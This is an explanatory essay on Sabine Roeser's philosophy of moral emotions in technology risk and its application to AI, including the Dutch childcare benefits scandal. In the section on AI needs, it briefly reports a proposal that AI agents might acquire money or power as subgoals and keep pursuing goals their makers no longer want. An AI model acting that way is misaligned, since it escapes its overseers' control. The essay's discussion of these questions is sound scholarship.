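# Sabine Roeser on Moral Emotions and the Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence

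## Why does Roeser think emotions belong in judgments about risk?

Sabine Roeser is a professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. She works on the ethics of risk, the study of when it is acceptable to expose people to a technology that may harm them. She argues that emotions such as fear, indignation and compassion can help people see what is morally at stake in such a technology, and that policy makers are wrong to dismiss those emotions as irrational. She developed this theory with nuclear power, carbon storage, vaccination and genetic modification in mind. Her work on artificial intelligence (AI) came later, and the theory is not specific to AI.

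According to TU Delft, Roeser took a degree in painting before studying philosophy and political science in Amsterdam, and then wrote a doctorate in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and how we could know they are true. She has worked at Delft since 2001. She is one of six principal investigators of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, a Dutch research programme in which she co-leads the work on emotions and on art. At the time of her inaugural lecture in February 2013, the news report *Choosing new technology?* (2013) quoted her saying that it is "precisely our emotions that bring moral views to the surface". She defends that idea at greatest length in her 2018 book, *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, where she sets out a philosophical theory of the emotions that risky technologies provoke and argues that moral emotions can play an important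 part in judging whether a risk is just, fair and respectful of people's autonomy.

### What the formula leaves out

Engineers and regulators usually define risk as the probability of an unwanted effect multiplied by its size. Roeser (2019), in *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies*, gives annual deaths as a typical measure. If a plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would kill 500 people, its risk is half a death a year. Risk-cost-benefit analysis adds up the risks of all the harms a technology might cause and weighs the total against the benefits. The method is attractive because it puts very different dangers on one scale and keeps a remote possibility from counting as if it were certain.

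In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, a 2012 handbook chapter, Roeser argues that the method resembles utilitarianism, the ethical theory on which the right action is the one with the greatest total benefit, and is open to the same objections. A total leaves out who bears the harm and who enjoys the benefit, whether the people at risk agreed to it, and whether the harm came from malice, from negligence or in spite of responsible conduct. She adds that road traffic and a nuclear reactor might have similar products of probability and harm, but a society can keep improving its roads, whereas a meltdown may be impossible to stop once it has begun and may harm future generations.

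An invented example, not Roeser's, shows the problem of distribution. Suppose two automated payment systems each have a 10% chance of an error, which would cost a million people €10 each in the first system and 1,000 families €10,000 each in the second. Either error would cost €10 million in total, so both systems have an expected loss of €1 million, and an analyst who looks only at expected loss will rank them as equal. Yet most people can absorb the loss of €10, while €10,000 may be everything a family has saved. The moral difference grows if the 1,000 families were already poor or had no say in whether their bank adopted the system.

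Cost-benefit analysis requires someone to choose how much weight each loss gets. Defenders of the method can respond to this objection by giving extra weight to losses that fall on poor people or that ruin someone, but this is a value choice, as is counting every euro the same. Roeser and Steinert (2023) similarly argue in *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility* that quantitative methods in general involve value choices, often problematic ones, that their users typically leave implicit.

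So far, this argument supports including ethics in judgments about risk, but it doesn't show that emotions belong there too. Someone could accept it and still leave the ethical questions to a committee of dispassionate philosophers. To make the case for emotions, Roeser draws on the psychology of risk.

### The case for keeping emotion out

From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied how laypeople think about danger. Roeser recounts that laypeople's estimates of how many deaths a year an activity caused were close to those of experts, but their judgments of how *risky* it was differed sharply. Experts treated the two questions as more or less the same, while laypeople also took other things into account. Slovic's group eventually listed 18 of these further considerations, including whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether alternatives exist, and whether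 those who bear the danger also get the benefits. Philosophers had raised much the same considerations against cost-benefit analysis, and Slovic came to think that the public might have a different conception of risk from the experts', rather than simply a mistaken one.

Later studies by Slovic, Melissa Finucane and others found that feelings, especially dread, strongly shape lay judgments of risk. People use their feelings about a thing as a shortcut to judging how dangerous it is, which the researchers called the affect heuristic. If emotions are irrational, as most researchers in the field assumed, this finding seems to undermine Slovic's earlier favorable view of the public's judgments.

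The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is sceptical of emotion's role in judgments about risk. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people tend to disregard how unlikely it is. His evidence includes experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic, and public reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax. He infers that governments need institutional safeguards against policies based on groundless fear. He extends the argument in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. In *Fear of Democracy*, a critique of that book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) describe his remedy as giving authority to politically insulated experts who use cost-benefit analysis. They object that he overlooks how much people's beliefs about danger depend on their cultural commitments. In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replies that this influence is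 a product of the ordinary limits of human reasoning, not an alternative explanation.

Sunstein holds that people fear some risks too much and others too little, and so neglect serious dangers. Roeser and Pesch (2016), referring to his work in *An emotional deliberation approach to risk*, acknowledge that rejecting a technology also carries risks. For example, a population that refuses a vaccine out of dread still faces the disease.

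Slovic's own view is somewhere in between. He distinguishes "risk as feeling" from "risk as analysis" and holds that analysis needs to correct feeling, although he also writes that emotions show people what they value. Roeser and Pesch see dual process theory, which Daniel Kahneman made famous, behind both men's positions. It divides thinking into a fast, intuitive "system 1" and a slow, analytical "system 2" that takes effort but gives more reliable results. Many of its defenders put emotion in system 1, which makes it easy to conclude that reason should overrule emotion.

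Some have applied that conclusion to ethics. The psychologist Joshua Greene reported that people who judge moral cases by adding up harms and benefits rely on brain areas associated with reasoning, while people who judge by respect for persons rely on areas associated with emotion. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer took this as a reason to trust the first kind of judgment more.

### From feeling to moral knowledge

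Roeser rejects the division between reason and emotion on which all this depends. She starts from the cognitive theory of emotions, a family of views in philosophy and psychology on which emotions are felt states that also contain judgments or perceptions of value. Her example in the 2012 chapter is guilt, which requires pangs but also involves the belief that one has done something wrong. Because of that belief, guilt can be mistaken in a way a headache cannot, as when a driver feels guilty about a collision that nobody could have prevented. If emotions can be mistaken, they can also be correct, so the brain areas Greene identified don't settle which judgments deserve trust. Roeser draws the opposite conclusion from his finding. If respect for persons involves emotion, she argues, that counts against a method that has no room for it.

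She also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients had lost the capacity for emotion through brain damage. They scored as high as before on intelligence tests and still knew in the abstract that one should not lie or steal. But in actual situations they behaved inconsiderately and could not work out what to do, and in a gambling experiment they took risks that other people found unacceptable. This is good evidence that practical judgment depends on having emotions, but much weaker evidence that a given emotion about a given technology is accurate.

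Roeser relies on a theory of moral knowledge she calls affectual intuitionism. Ethical intuitionists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, and that people can know some of these truths directly, without deriving them from other beliefs. One example would be that all human beings have equal worth. Older intuitionists thought that people grasp such truths through reason, much as they grasp mathematical axioms. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2020), a reply to critics with the same title as her book, Roeser says that moral intuitions are "paradigmatically" cognitive emotions, and she prefers to compare them with perception. She grants that the comparison has limits, since people cannot see unfairness the way they see a colour, and they must know the facts of a case before they can respond to it. She also thinks that fairness, autonomy and well-being have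 to be weighed afresh in each case, because no single principle settles them all, and that emotions are well suited to picking up the fine differences between situations.

Many philosophers doubt that such independent moral truths exist. Roeser thinks her theory is stronger with them, but she accepts that a reader can reject them and still keep her account of how emotions inform moral judgment.

Roeser applies this theory to Slovic's laypeople, arguing that they notice the ethical side of risk *because* they respond to it emotionally. Indignation can alert people to a danger imposed on them against their will, sympathy can alert them to an unfair division of burdens and benefits, and fear can signal a threat to well-being. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, she also counts enthusiasm as a possible sign of a technology's real benefits. Applied to the two payment systems, her view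 would suggest that compassion for a family that loses its savings draws attention to a difference that the equal totals leave out.

This explanation of Slovic's results is attractive, but other explanations also fit them. Laypeople might care about consent and fairness because they will live next to the plant, or because nobody trained them to equate risk with deaths per year. Studies showing that the public is both more emotional and more attentive to fairness do not by themselves prove that the emotion causes the attention. Roeser presents her view as a stronger interpretation of Slovic's findings than his own.

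Roeser also wavers somewhat on how much to claim. Roeser and Pesch write that emotions are necessary for grasping the ethical aspects of risk. In the 2020 reply, Roeser says that she argues for their importance "rather than necessity", and allows that some moral intuitions may be purely rational. Yet in the same reply she lists emotions, along with empirical knowledge and logical reasoning, among the capacities that moral knowledge needs. The most plausible reading is more modest than "necessary" suggests, and easier to defend: someone can reason about ethics in general terms without feeling much, but will judge badly in concrete cases if emotion plays no part.

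Roeser and Pesch also accept that emotions can cloud people's understanding of evidence about risk. Roeser's usual example is fear of flying, which often persists however many statistics on air safety a person sees. When an emotion rests on a factual error, she wants facts to correct it, but she thinks experts must present those facts in a form that people can take in emotionally. She therefore still considers quantitative information indispensable, and she can accept much of what Sunstein found about probability neglect while rejecting his conclusion that emotion has no place in policy.

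It is hard to tell which kind of case one is looking at. Someone might still dread a nuclear meltdown after hearing that the chance is tiny. Sunstein would suspect that the person is ignoring the probability. Roeser observes that in such debates experts stress the low probability while laypeople are mainly concerned with the consequences, and she thinks it reasonable to discuss the ethics of a possible catastrophe even when it is unlikely. Both descriptions can fit the same person, so one has to ask what the fear is about to choose between them.

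### The technocratic and populist pitfalls

Policy makers often fail to examine the values behind the public's emotions about risk, and Roeser names two ways this happens. In the technocratic pitfall, they base risk policy only on formal, quantitative methods and set the public's emotions aside. In the populist pitfall, they pay attention to those emotions, but only as a political force.

Roeser's best illustration of the technocratic and populist pitfalls is the Dutch government's attempt to store captured carbon dioxide underground. The government first chose a site under the town of Barendrecht. Experts told worried residents that there was no risk, and officials dismissed the residents' concerns as emotional. Roeser and Pesch add that two ministers opened a local debate by telling the audience that the decision had already been made. The meeting turned hostile, and the government eventually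 withdrew the plan. Roeser counts this as the technocratic pitfall. The government then looked to the thinly populated province of Groningen, where people asked why they should accept what others had refused. By Roeser's account, politicians gave up this time for lack of public support before any real debate had taken place, which she counts as the populist pitfall.

A second example is less convincing. In the magazine essay, Roeser cites Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident as a case of bowing to public emotion without debate. The decision was fast, but Germans had been arguing about nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had already put a phase-out into law in 2002.

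Her definition of the populist pitfall has also shifted. In the 2012 chapter and the magazine essay, it means treating public emotion as a fixed fact and giving way to it. In her 2024 slides, *Emotions, Ethics, and Risky Technologies*, she describes it as using supposedly irrational emotions to create support for risky technologies. A minister who cancels a project because of an outcry would fit the earlier definition, and a company that sells one with cheerful advertisements would fit the later one. Both assume that an emotion contains no reasons that anyone could discuss. Roeser's alternative, which she calls emotional deliberation, uses people's emotions as the starting point for discussing their values.

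## What can public hopes, fears and distrust reveal about AI?

Roeser applied her theory of moral emotions to AI in a keynote lecture on 7 October 2021, at a conference hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The conference website has her abstract, *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but no slides or text of the lecture. In the abstract, she argues that moral emotions can contribute greatly to judging whether a technology such as AI respects justice, fairness, dignity, responsibility and autonomy. But she doesn't mention any particular AI system or explain which emotion would alert people to which value.

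Roeser and Pesch had made those connections five years earlier for risky technologies in general. They linked enthusiasm to benefits, fear to threats to well-being, sympathy to fair distribution and indignation to violated autonomy. They did not discuss AI, so the applications that follow are not theirs unless noted.

### Four emotions and distrust

A deaf student may be delighted with software that captions a lecture as the lecturer speaks. Her enthusiasm points to a real benefit that an estimate of the hours saved would miss, which is that she can follow along with everyone else. A translator may fear that the same kind of software will take away her livelihood, a threat to her well-being even if the program never malfunctions.

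In the Dutch tax benefits scandal, the authorities used an automated system that singled out families with dual citizenship and non-Western immigration backgrounds, and they demanded enormous repayments over tiny mistakes. Danielsen and Roeser (2025) argue in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment* that a compassionate perspective could have alerted people to the injustice and to the families' vulnerability.

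*In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, a commentary on Roeser's book by the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2020), opens with an episode in Arizona. Companies were testing self-driving cars on public streets, and one of Uber's had killed a local resident. Some people threw rocks at the cars, slashed their tyres or waved guns at them. One man complained that he didn't want to be the companies' "real-world mistake". Nobody had asked these residents to consent to the experiment, and on Roeser's theory their indignation could draw attention to that, though it would not justify attacking the cars or waving guns at them.

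Steinert and Roeser (2020), in *Emotions, values and technology*, distinguish between the characteristics of a technology, its use, and the way someone introduces it, including how the decision was made. People can be right to be angry about how self-driving cars came to be on their street even if they are wrong to fear the cars. A company that answers that its cars are safer than human drivers might not address that anger, even if the claim is true.

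Danielsen and Roeser suggest how to add distrust to Roeser and Pesch's four links. They write that trust is valuable because people need relationships with others, and that emotions can be evaluations of whether a given person is trustworthy. Because this point is about persons, it applies more easily to the companies that build AI and the agencies that use it than to the software. A patient might distrust a diagnostic program because she thinks it makes mistakes, and good test results could change her mind. But if she suspects that the hospital bought the program to cut staff and won't admit it, the test results would be irrelevant to her distrust.

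Roeser and Pesch think an emotion that persists despite scientific evidence may indicate a lack of trust in the authorities. They warn that officials who dismiss the emotion can make the distrust look justified, and that officials who avoid the subject seem to have something to hide. The Dutch families had good grounds for distrust, since the government took years to acknowledge the problem and in 2025 many of them were still waiting for the compensation it had promised.

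### What an opinion poll leaves out

Pollsters often ask people whether AI makes them feel more excited or more concerned. The answers can show how common a feeling is, but not what it is about, which is most of what Roeser would want to know. The translator is worried about her income, the Dutch parent about unfair treatment and the man in Arizona about being part of an experiment, but all three might choose "more concerned". A policy that reassured one of them might not reassure the others.

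Steinert and Roeser discuss several features of emotions that simple questionnaires handle badly. One is that people can have positive and negative emotions at the same time, which may indicate that two of their values conflict. A nurse might be glad that a program writes up her notes but uneasy that it records her patients. If she has to pick one answer, the poll misses the useful information, which is that saving time conflicts with protecting privacy. Steinert and Roeser suggest asking people to keep diaries of their emotions or encouraging them to talk about their ambivalence in interviews.

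They also point out that fear may influence how someone answers a questionnaire even if she believes the technology is safe. Many questions about AI also require people to guess how they will feel in the future, which psychologists have found people do poorly. People overestimate how intense their reactions will be and underestimate how quickly they will recover from a bad event. Someone who expects to hate working alongside AI may be used to it within a year. That wouldn't show that her objection was mistaken, since people can get used to unfair treatment too.

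### Telling informative emotions from misleading ones

If emotions can be right or wrong, people need a way to tell which are which. Steinert and Roeser call an emotion *fitting* when its object really is the way the person feels it to be. To fear something is to experience it as dangerous, so fear of a harmless dog isn't fitting. They distinguish this from whether an emotion is socially appropriate. A joke can be funny even when it would be wrong to laugh. Similarly, an employee who loses her temper over new monitoring software may break office norms, but her anger is still fitting if the software really is intrusive.

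A misinformed fear is the easiest to deal with. If someone fears an app because he wrongly believes it records his conversations, the facts should help. But sometimes the fear survives the correction. Then, according to Steinert and Roeser, the belief may be right and the emotion wrong, the emotion may be right and the belief wrong, or both may be right because they concern different aspects of the technology. A passenger might accept that a driverless taxi is unlikely to crash and remain uneasy because nobody can tell her who would be responsible for a crash. Steinert and Roeser recommend against automatically favoring the "rational" judgment.

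This advice is sensible, but it needs a limit. Steinert and Roeser allow that a persistent fear may have reasons that the person cannot yet access, though someone could defend any fear this way. If a serious conversation has revealed no value that the technology threatens, it seems reasonable to conclude that the fear is probably mistaken.

Prejudice is a harder case, particularly when a whole group shares it. Steinert and Roeser borrow a test from the philosopher Mikko Salmela. A group's emotion is fitting only if it follows from the group's shared concerns, and if those concerns belong to a coherent outlook that the members don't protect by ignoring available evidence. Salmela's example is a racist group's contempt for immigrants, which follows from the members' beliefs but fails the test because they keep those beliefs by disregarding the evidence against them. Steinert and Roeser add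 in a note that being rational in this sense may not be enough to be morally right, since a person can be both rational and racist.

So the test can detect a prejudice that depends on false beliefs but miss one that depends on a bad value. Danielsen and Roeser's answer to bad values is that feelings of compassion, and of respect for everyone's dignity and worth, need to counteract racist and xenophobic emotions. I find this convincing as ethics, but it means public feeling can't by itself show which values should prevail.

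In the Dutch scandal, for example, public emotion may have helped to produce an unjust system, though compassion could have exposed its injustice. Danielsen and Roeser place the measures behind the scandal in the context of growing anti-immigration sentiment in Dutch society.

Companies and campaigners can also manufacture emotions. A feeling produced this way should be checked, but it may still be appropriate, because a firm that frightens people about a rival's product may be telling the truth. Harm can also come from what people do with an emotion. Steinert and Roeser mention that fear of terrorism can lead a group to support more surveillance, which reduces its own members' privacy. Feelings about one technology can also affect how people judge another. They cite a finding that people's attitudes to genetically modified food influence their judgments of nanotechnology. Anger about one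 chatbot might similarly affect how people judge software for reading X-rays. It helps to ask whether people would still feel the same after learning who encouraged the feeling, and why.

### The 2020 symposium

The journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published a symposium on Roeser's book in 2020, in which critics pressed her on these difficulties. In *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm (2020) asks whether emotions can guide people beyond immediate situations, how to distinguish accurate emotions from ones that merely reflect existing beliefs and experiences, and whether emotions tend to get things right by default.

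Hayenhjelm finds Roeser's theory most convincing for simple cases where an onlooker can see nearly everything that matters, such as a baby abandoned in the baking sun or a thief taking a phone from someone's pocket. Decisions about risk are seldom like this, and when a case is abstract, the way someone describes it already influences what seems morally important. This objection is especially strong for AI. Hardly anyone can watch a program sort job applications, so most people respond to a news story, a film or a company's account of it.

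In her reply, Roeser says that emotions also have a role in deliberating about complex and distant situations. She accepts that they won't be as reliable there, but argues that more purely rational capacities also become more fallible when a case is complex. She adds that abstraction can leave people with too little understanding of how events affect others. These points show that emotion is not uniquely unreliable, but not that people's feelings about a system they have never seen are a good guide to it.

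Roeser responds to the worry about accuracy by saying that moral truths set the standard, but that people have only fallible means of grasping them. Empirical knowledge, logic and emotion each need a different kind of check. She argues that nobody can verify a moral insight without emotional sensitivity, just as nobody can verify a logical argument by observation alone. She therefore wants people to examine their emotions using facts, arguments, further emotions and other people's viewpoints, and to stay humble even when they agree, since agreement can keep a group from noticing its own errors.

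Hayenhjelm had asked for a criterion, and Roeser offers something closer to a procedure. It resembles how people check their eyesight, by looking again and asking what others see. But people who disagree about a colour can also measure the light, while people who disagree about whether a hiring program is unfair have no comparable instrument. If everyone consulted shares a prejudice, comparing feelings might strengthen it. The procedure is still useful because it can expose factual errors and bring in people whom the prejudice would harm.

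Hayenhjelm also doubts that Roeser's theory gives a reason to involve the public, since one very competent person could in principle supply the moral insight. She prefers democratic reasons for involving the public. Roeser concedes that one person could be enough in theory, but replies that in practice everyone misses something, and that different people notice different moral features of a case. She sees this argument as an addition to the democratic reasons.

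Nyholm mainly criticizes Roeser's belief in independent moral truths. He says it would be disrespectful to try to settle a dispute by telling the other side that its moral perception is less developed. Roeser says she wouldn't recommend this either. She thinks arguments may fail to persuade a racist who rejects human equality from the start, but an appeal to compassion might succeed. Steinert, another contributor to the symposium, asks how people could cultivate better emotions. Roeser replies that emotional education should be part of the whole curriculum, including medicine, economics and technology.

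### Reassurance, alarm and AI risk

Roeser's recommendations for risk communication follow from this view of emotions as fallible but informative. She and Pesch object that experts often treat communication as one-way, and they want experts and the public to listen to each other. They say that people who try to reassure the public typically claim to respect its emotions but tell it that it is scientifically wrong. Roeser and Pesch would have them ask what the emotions are about. They also say that public support should be a welcome by-product of a fair procedure, never a goal to pursue at all costs.

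The organisers of a scare campaign, like people who set out to reassure, have decided in advance what the audience should feel. Roeser doesn't want communication to be unemotional. She and Pesch write that people can care about distant strangers if someone presents the strangers' fate in an emotionally engaging way. A campaigner could use the same technique to manipulate. Roeser and Pesch draw on the political theorist Cheryl Hall, who acknowledges this danger and argues that educating emotions properly means enabling people to form and change their own. One practical difference between such education and manipulation is whether the speaker gives people the means to disagree, including opposing evidence.

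Roeser's *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates* cites the risk ethicist Sven Ove Hansson, who observes that scientists mainly try to avoid false alarms. In public policy, it is often more important to avoid the opposite mistake of calling a technology safe when it isn't. Roeser connects this with care for others and with the precautionary principle, but adds that caution has ethical drawbacks of its own that people must examine.

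Under these recommendations, an AI developer would need to do more than state that its tests found no evidence of danger. Such a statement can be accurate and still mislead people who take it to mean that the system is safe. The developer would need to explain what it tested, what it still doesn't know and who would bear the harm if it were wrong. It could also ask a question that Roeser and Pesch propose for public debates: "Under what conditions would you be less worried?" Asking would be pointless if the developer had already decided to release the system regardless of the answers.

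The most alarming statements about AI concern existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. Danielsen and Roeser report that leading developers and philosophers have warned of this, and that some have proposed a moratorium on AI development. They also report the criticism that such warnings add to the hype and distract from more urgent problems, including bias, unfairness, lack of transparency and environmental harm. They don't say who is right, and Roeser takes no side in the 2021 abstract or in her essay on political debates. The 2025 paper concentrates on harms to people's values from systems already in use or under development, but this focus doesn't imply that the warnings are mistaken.

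Her theory does not settle the dispute. Few people need to feel fear to know that extinction would be bad. People disagree mainly about how likely it is and whether warning of it draws attention away from other harms, and Roeser accepts that evidence has to correct emotions on matters of fact. Emotions might be more informative about who has the right to decide to take the risk. Someone who thinks the danger is small could still be indignant that a few companies are accepting it on everyone's behalf, much as the man in Arizona objected to an experiment he had never agreed to join.

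## Why does she say AI should support moral decisions but not make them?

Roeser's fullest answer is in the 2025 paper she wrote with Maria Danielsen, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway. They conclude that decision-making that affects human values "should at most be supported by AI, not replaced by it". They say this because they think AI lacks something that moral judgment requires, not because current systems make too many mistakes. They point out that toasters and drills lack it too, but nobody uses those for tasks that involve moral reasoning.

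### From needs to values to emotions

The argument begins with the philosopher Soran Reader's definition of needs as "inalienable requirements without which our very being is at ...". A being whose needs go unmet is damaged or incomplete. Reader holds that the most important human values come from these needs. For example, a secure income matters to people partly because they need food and shelter.

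Danielsen and Roeser draw on Martha Nussbaum to link values and emotions. She regards emotions as judgments about things that matter to a person's flourishing and that the person doesn't fully control. Someone who grieves, for example, recognises the importance of a relationship she has lost. Danielsen and Roeser add that emotions also have a bodily side and move people to act, which Nussbaum doesn't always emphasise. In the combined view, which they call the needs-values-emotions nexus, human needs are a source of human values, which are in turn a source of emotions.

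Nussbaum might not accept all of it, because in her political philosophy she objects to theories of universal needs. She developed the capabilities approach with Amartya Sen as an alternative. Danielsen and Roeser reply that in her work on emotions, Nussbaum herself describes them as acknowledging our neediness.

AI systems are not alive and have no bodies that can go hungry or fall ill. Danielsen and Roeser infer that these systems have no needs in Reader's sense, and therefore no human values or emotions. They conclude that AI cannot genuinely reason according to moral values or values concerned with relationships and flourishing. They allow that people might partly delegate reasoning about instrumental values, such as economic ones, to AI.

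They find support in an essay by Nussbaum about mortality. She argues that courage is a way of acting in the face of death, so a being that runs no risk of dying cannot be courageous, and its love for a friend cannot include a willingness to die for her. A program that advises firefighters whether to enter a burning building is in a similar position because it risks nothing itself.

An anonymous reviewer asked whether AI might have needs after all. Danielsen and Roeser consider a 2024 article by Bales and colleagues, who propose that some advanced systems are likely to act as agents with goals. A system that aims to reduce crime or prove a theorem might adopt subgoals such as acquiring money or power. Danielsen and Roeser accept that these subgoals could function for AI as needs do for people, but argue that any values that grew out of them would differ from human values and not be moral.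 They add that human needs serve the flourishing of a being with its own point of view, while a machine's needs make sense only in relation to human purposes. A car, for example, needs fuel because people want to travel.

The first part of this reply is convincing, and it strengthens the case for caution, because a system with non-moral values of its own would be a worse judge than a system with none. The comparison with a car is weaker, because an AI agent might keep pursuing a goal after its makers no longer wanted it to. The reply then depends on whether things can go well or badly *for the system itself*. Having a body wouldn't settle that, since a robot with a flat battery has a body and lacks something it requires, but few people would think it suffers.

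### Can a system track values it doesn't have?

Even if human values come from human needs, a being without those needs might still work out what the values require. A doctor born without the ability to feel pain could still learn when patients need relief. She would have other needs to draw on, and AI has none. But language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people need, fear and resent, so they might learn much of what the doctor knows second-hand. Nussbaum's argument shows that an immortal being could not *have* courage. She also thinks that self-sacrifice would be "completely mysterious and obscure" to beings with no sense of mortality, which is harder to believe of a system trained on what mortals have written about it.

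Roeser has allowed that some moral intuitions can be purely rational. If they can, a lack of emotion doesn't by itself rule out all moral knowledge.

Danielsen and Roeser claim that AI has no moral point of view of its own and that it is insensitive to human values. These claims need different evidence. Experiments that compare a language model's moral judgments with those of people or professional ethicists bear on the second claim. If a model did well across many unfamiliar cases, that would count against inferring that AI can't respond to values because it has no needs, but it wouldn't show that the model cares about anything. If the model did badly, the cause might be its training rather than its lack of a body.

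Such experiments also have limits. A model that agrees with most people will share their prejudices, and whoever writes a test case has usually picked out the facts that matter, whereas an official reading a file has to notice them. Damasio's patients could state moral rules but behaved inconsiderately, so good answers may not predict good conduct. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because those patients had lost something human judgment normally relies on, and a machine may work differently.

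Studies of emotion-like states inside language models are relevant to the premise that AI has no emotions. Suppose researchers found a state that represents danger and makes a model's answers more cautious, much as fear makes a person more careful. Danielsen and Roeser could still deny that it was an emotion, because nobody had shown that the model felt it or had anything to lose. If it were an emotion, then some emotions would not depend on needs. The nexus might still describe human beings, but they could no longer use it to show that AI must lack emotions.

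A stronger reason for keeping people in charge is that someone must answer for the decision. Even if a program is right to refuse a family's claim for benefits, the family can reasonably expect a person to explain the refusal and reconsider it. Danielsen and Roeser mention responsibility often, but they base their argument mainly on what AI lacks.

### What happened in the Dutch benefits scandal

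Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which they call the tax benefits scandal. They date its causes to around 2005 and blame an AI system built on racist assumptions. By their account, parents who made a mistake were blacklisted, and the system itself demanded the repayments. Official investigations confirm the discrimination and the ruined lives, but attribute less of the harm to the software and more to the law and officials.

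The harsh rules came before the software. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) reports that the 2005 benefits law had no hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had recommended one. The cabinet refused, in effect because it thought the benefits office should work like a machine.

The office then adopted an "all or nothing" policy. A parent who had forgotten a signature or failed to pay part of her own contribution could have to repay a whole year's allowance, which she had already spent on childcare. The law did not require this, and the government's lawyer had advised in 2009 that the office could ask for less. The Council of State nevertheless upheld the policy until October 2019. Parents whom officials suspected of malice or gross negligence couldn't get a personal repayment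 plan, and some faced the seizure of their cars or the forced sale of their homes.

The office began using its risk-scoring model only in 2013. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, explains how it worked. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores, but could not see which indicators had produced those scores.

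One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority found documents showing its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013. The authority judged this discriminatory. Amnesty International called it racial profiling (DutchNews.nl, 2021), which supports Danielsen and Roeser's charge of racist assumptions. They also say the system singled out dual citizens, but the model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality simply as Dutch. Officials did look up second nationalities in separate investigations of suspected organised fraud.

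The office's reason for removing the nationality indicator supports Danielsen and Roeser's argument better than anything they mention. The office dropped the indicator in 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications. While it did help, nothing in the procedure gave anyone a reason to remove it. Danielsen and Roeser object to judging individuals by their membership in a riskier group, and greater accuracy would not resolve that objection.

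*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis from 2022, reports that 21% of the childcare applicants the model selected did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. The selected applicants had an average income of about €15,000, compared with €38,000 for all recipients. The analysts attribute part of this pattern to the benefits system, in which people with low incomes receive the largest allowances and so risk the largest repayments. They also acknowledge that extra checks could do disproportionate harm, because a small error could have large consequences once an official found it.

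Those officials made every decision about the selected applications. A witness told a later parliamentary inquiry, "They were not automated decisions" (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). In a study of its own model, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office counted almost 93,000 selected applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. Of the roughly 80,000 people selected, about 5,500 are officially recognised victims of the scandal. The study found no sign that staff treated these applicants more harshly than people they checked for other reasons.

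That finding doesn't rule out a problem with the model, because the study did not examine whether it had selected the right people. The office's own employees also reviewed the files, although two outside professors checked the method and results. Even if every check is harsh, bias in choosing whom to check affects who suffers. In *System failure in the digital welfare state*, the legal scholar Bouwmeester (2023) gives the software a larger role, describing the anti-fraud policy as based on a risk-detection algorithm. He estimates that the policy wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. But the "all or nothing" policy was older than the model, and officials also cut off whole groups of parents because they suspected a particular childcare provider.

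The blacklist was also a separate matter. According to DutchNews.nl (2022), it covered more than benefits and included only some of the affected parents.

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the later inquiry, blames the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts, and warns that something similar could happen again. Danielsen and Roeser share this worry and point to signs of another case. In November 2024 the data protection authority found that the student finance agency had broken privacy law with an algorithm it used to check grants for students living away from home. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that the authority found the agency's use of the algorithm discriminatory.

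### The people who were already involved

If officials with bodies, needs and emotions made these decisions, human involvement was not enough to prevent the injustice. Danielsen and Roeser partly answer this problem with their view that compassion must counteract prejudiced emotions. They adapt the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" to "moral garbage in, moral garbage out", and argue that it took a caring perspective to see what was wrong with the assumptions behind the system.

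They also write that public institutions still depend on employees with the integrity and courage to resist unethical demands. Nussbaum's point about courage applies here, because an official who refuses to stop a family's allowance may lose her career, a risk the software doesn't face.

But some officials noticed the harm. According to the 2020 report by the Dutch House of Representatives, in late 2012 civil servants advised Frans Weekers, the state secretary in charge, not to reclaim every year's allowance from parents who had used a childcare provider called De Appelbloesem. They mentioned the far-reaching consequences and the risk of bad publicity. Weekers at first wanted to be even more lenient and ask only for the contributions the parents had failed to pay. Then the Council of State upheld full recovery in that case, his officials told him he had no other legal option, and he gave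 way. In 2014 tax officials again proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contributions, but the social affairs ministry did not want a change and neither minister pursued it.

Whatever these people felt, concern about the parents had reached the top of the ministry before the model came into use. They lacked a rule that allowed them to act on that concern, or the determination to change the rules. More compassion might have given them the determination. A hardship clause would have helped even the parents whose files reached an official of only ordinary kindness.

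### What responsible design would require

Danielsen and Roeser endorse the familiar demands that AI should be transparent and explainable, that there should be a "human in the loop", and that people should have meaningful human control, meaning they can understand, steer and answer for what an automated system does. They also want strict requirements for governments and companies that develop or use AI. They add that designers and users should pay explicit attention to compassion, care and feelings of responsibility towards the people a system may affect.

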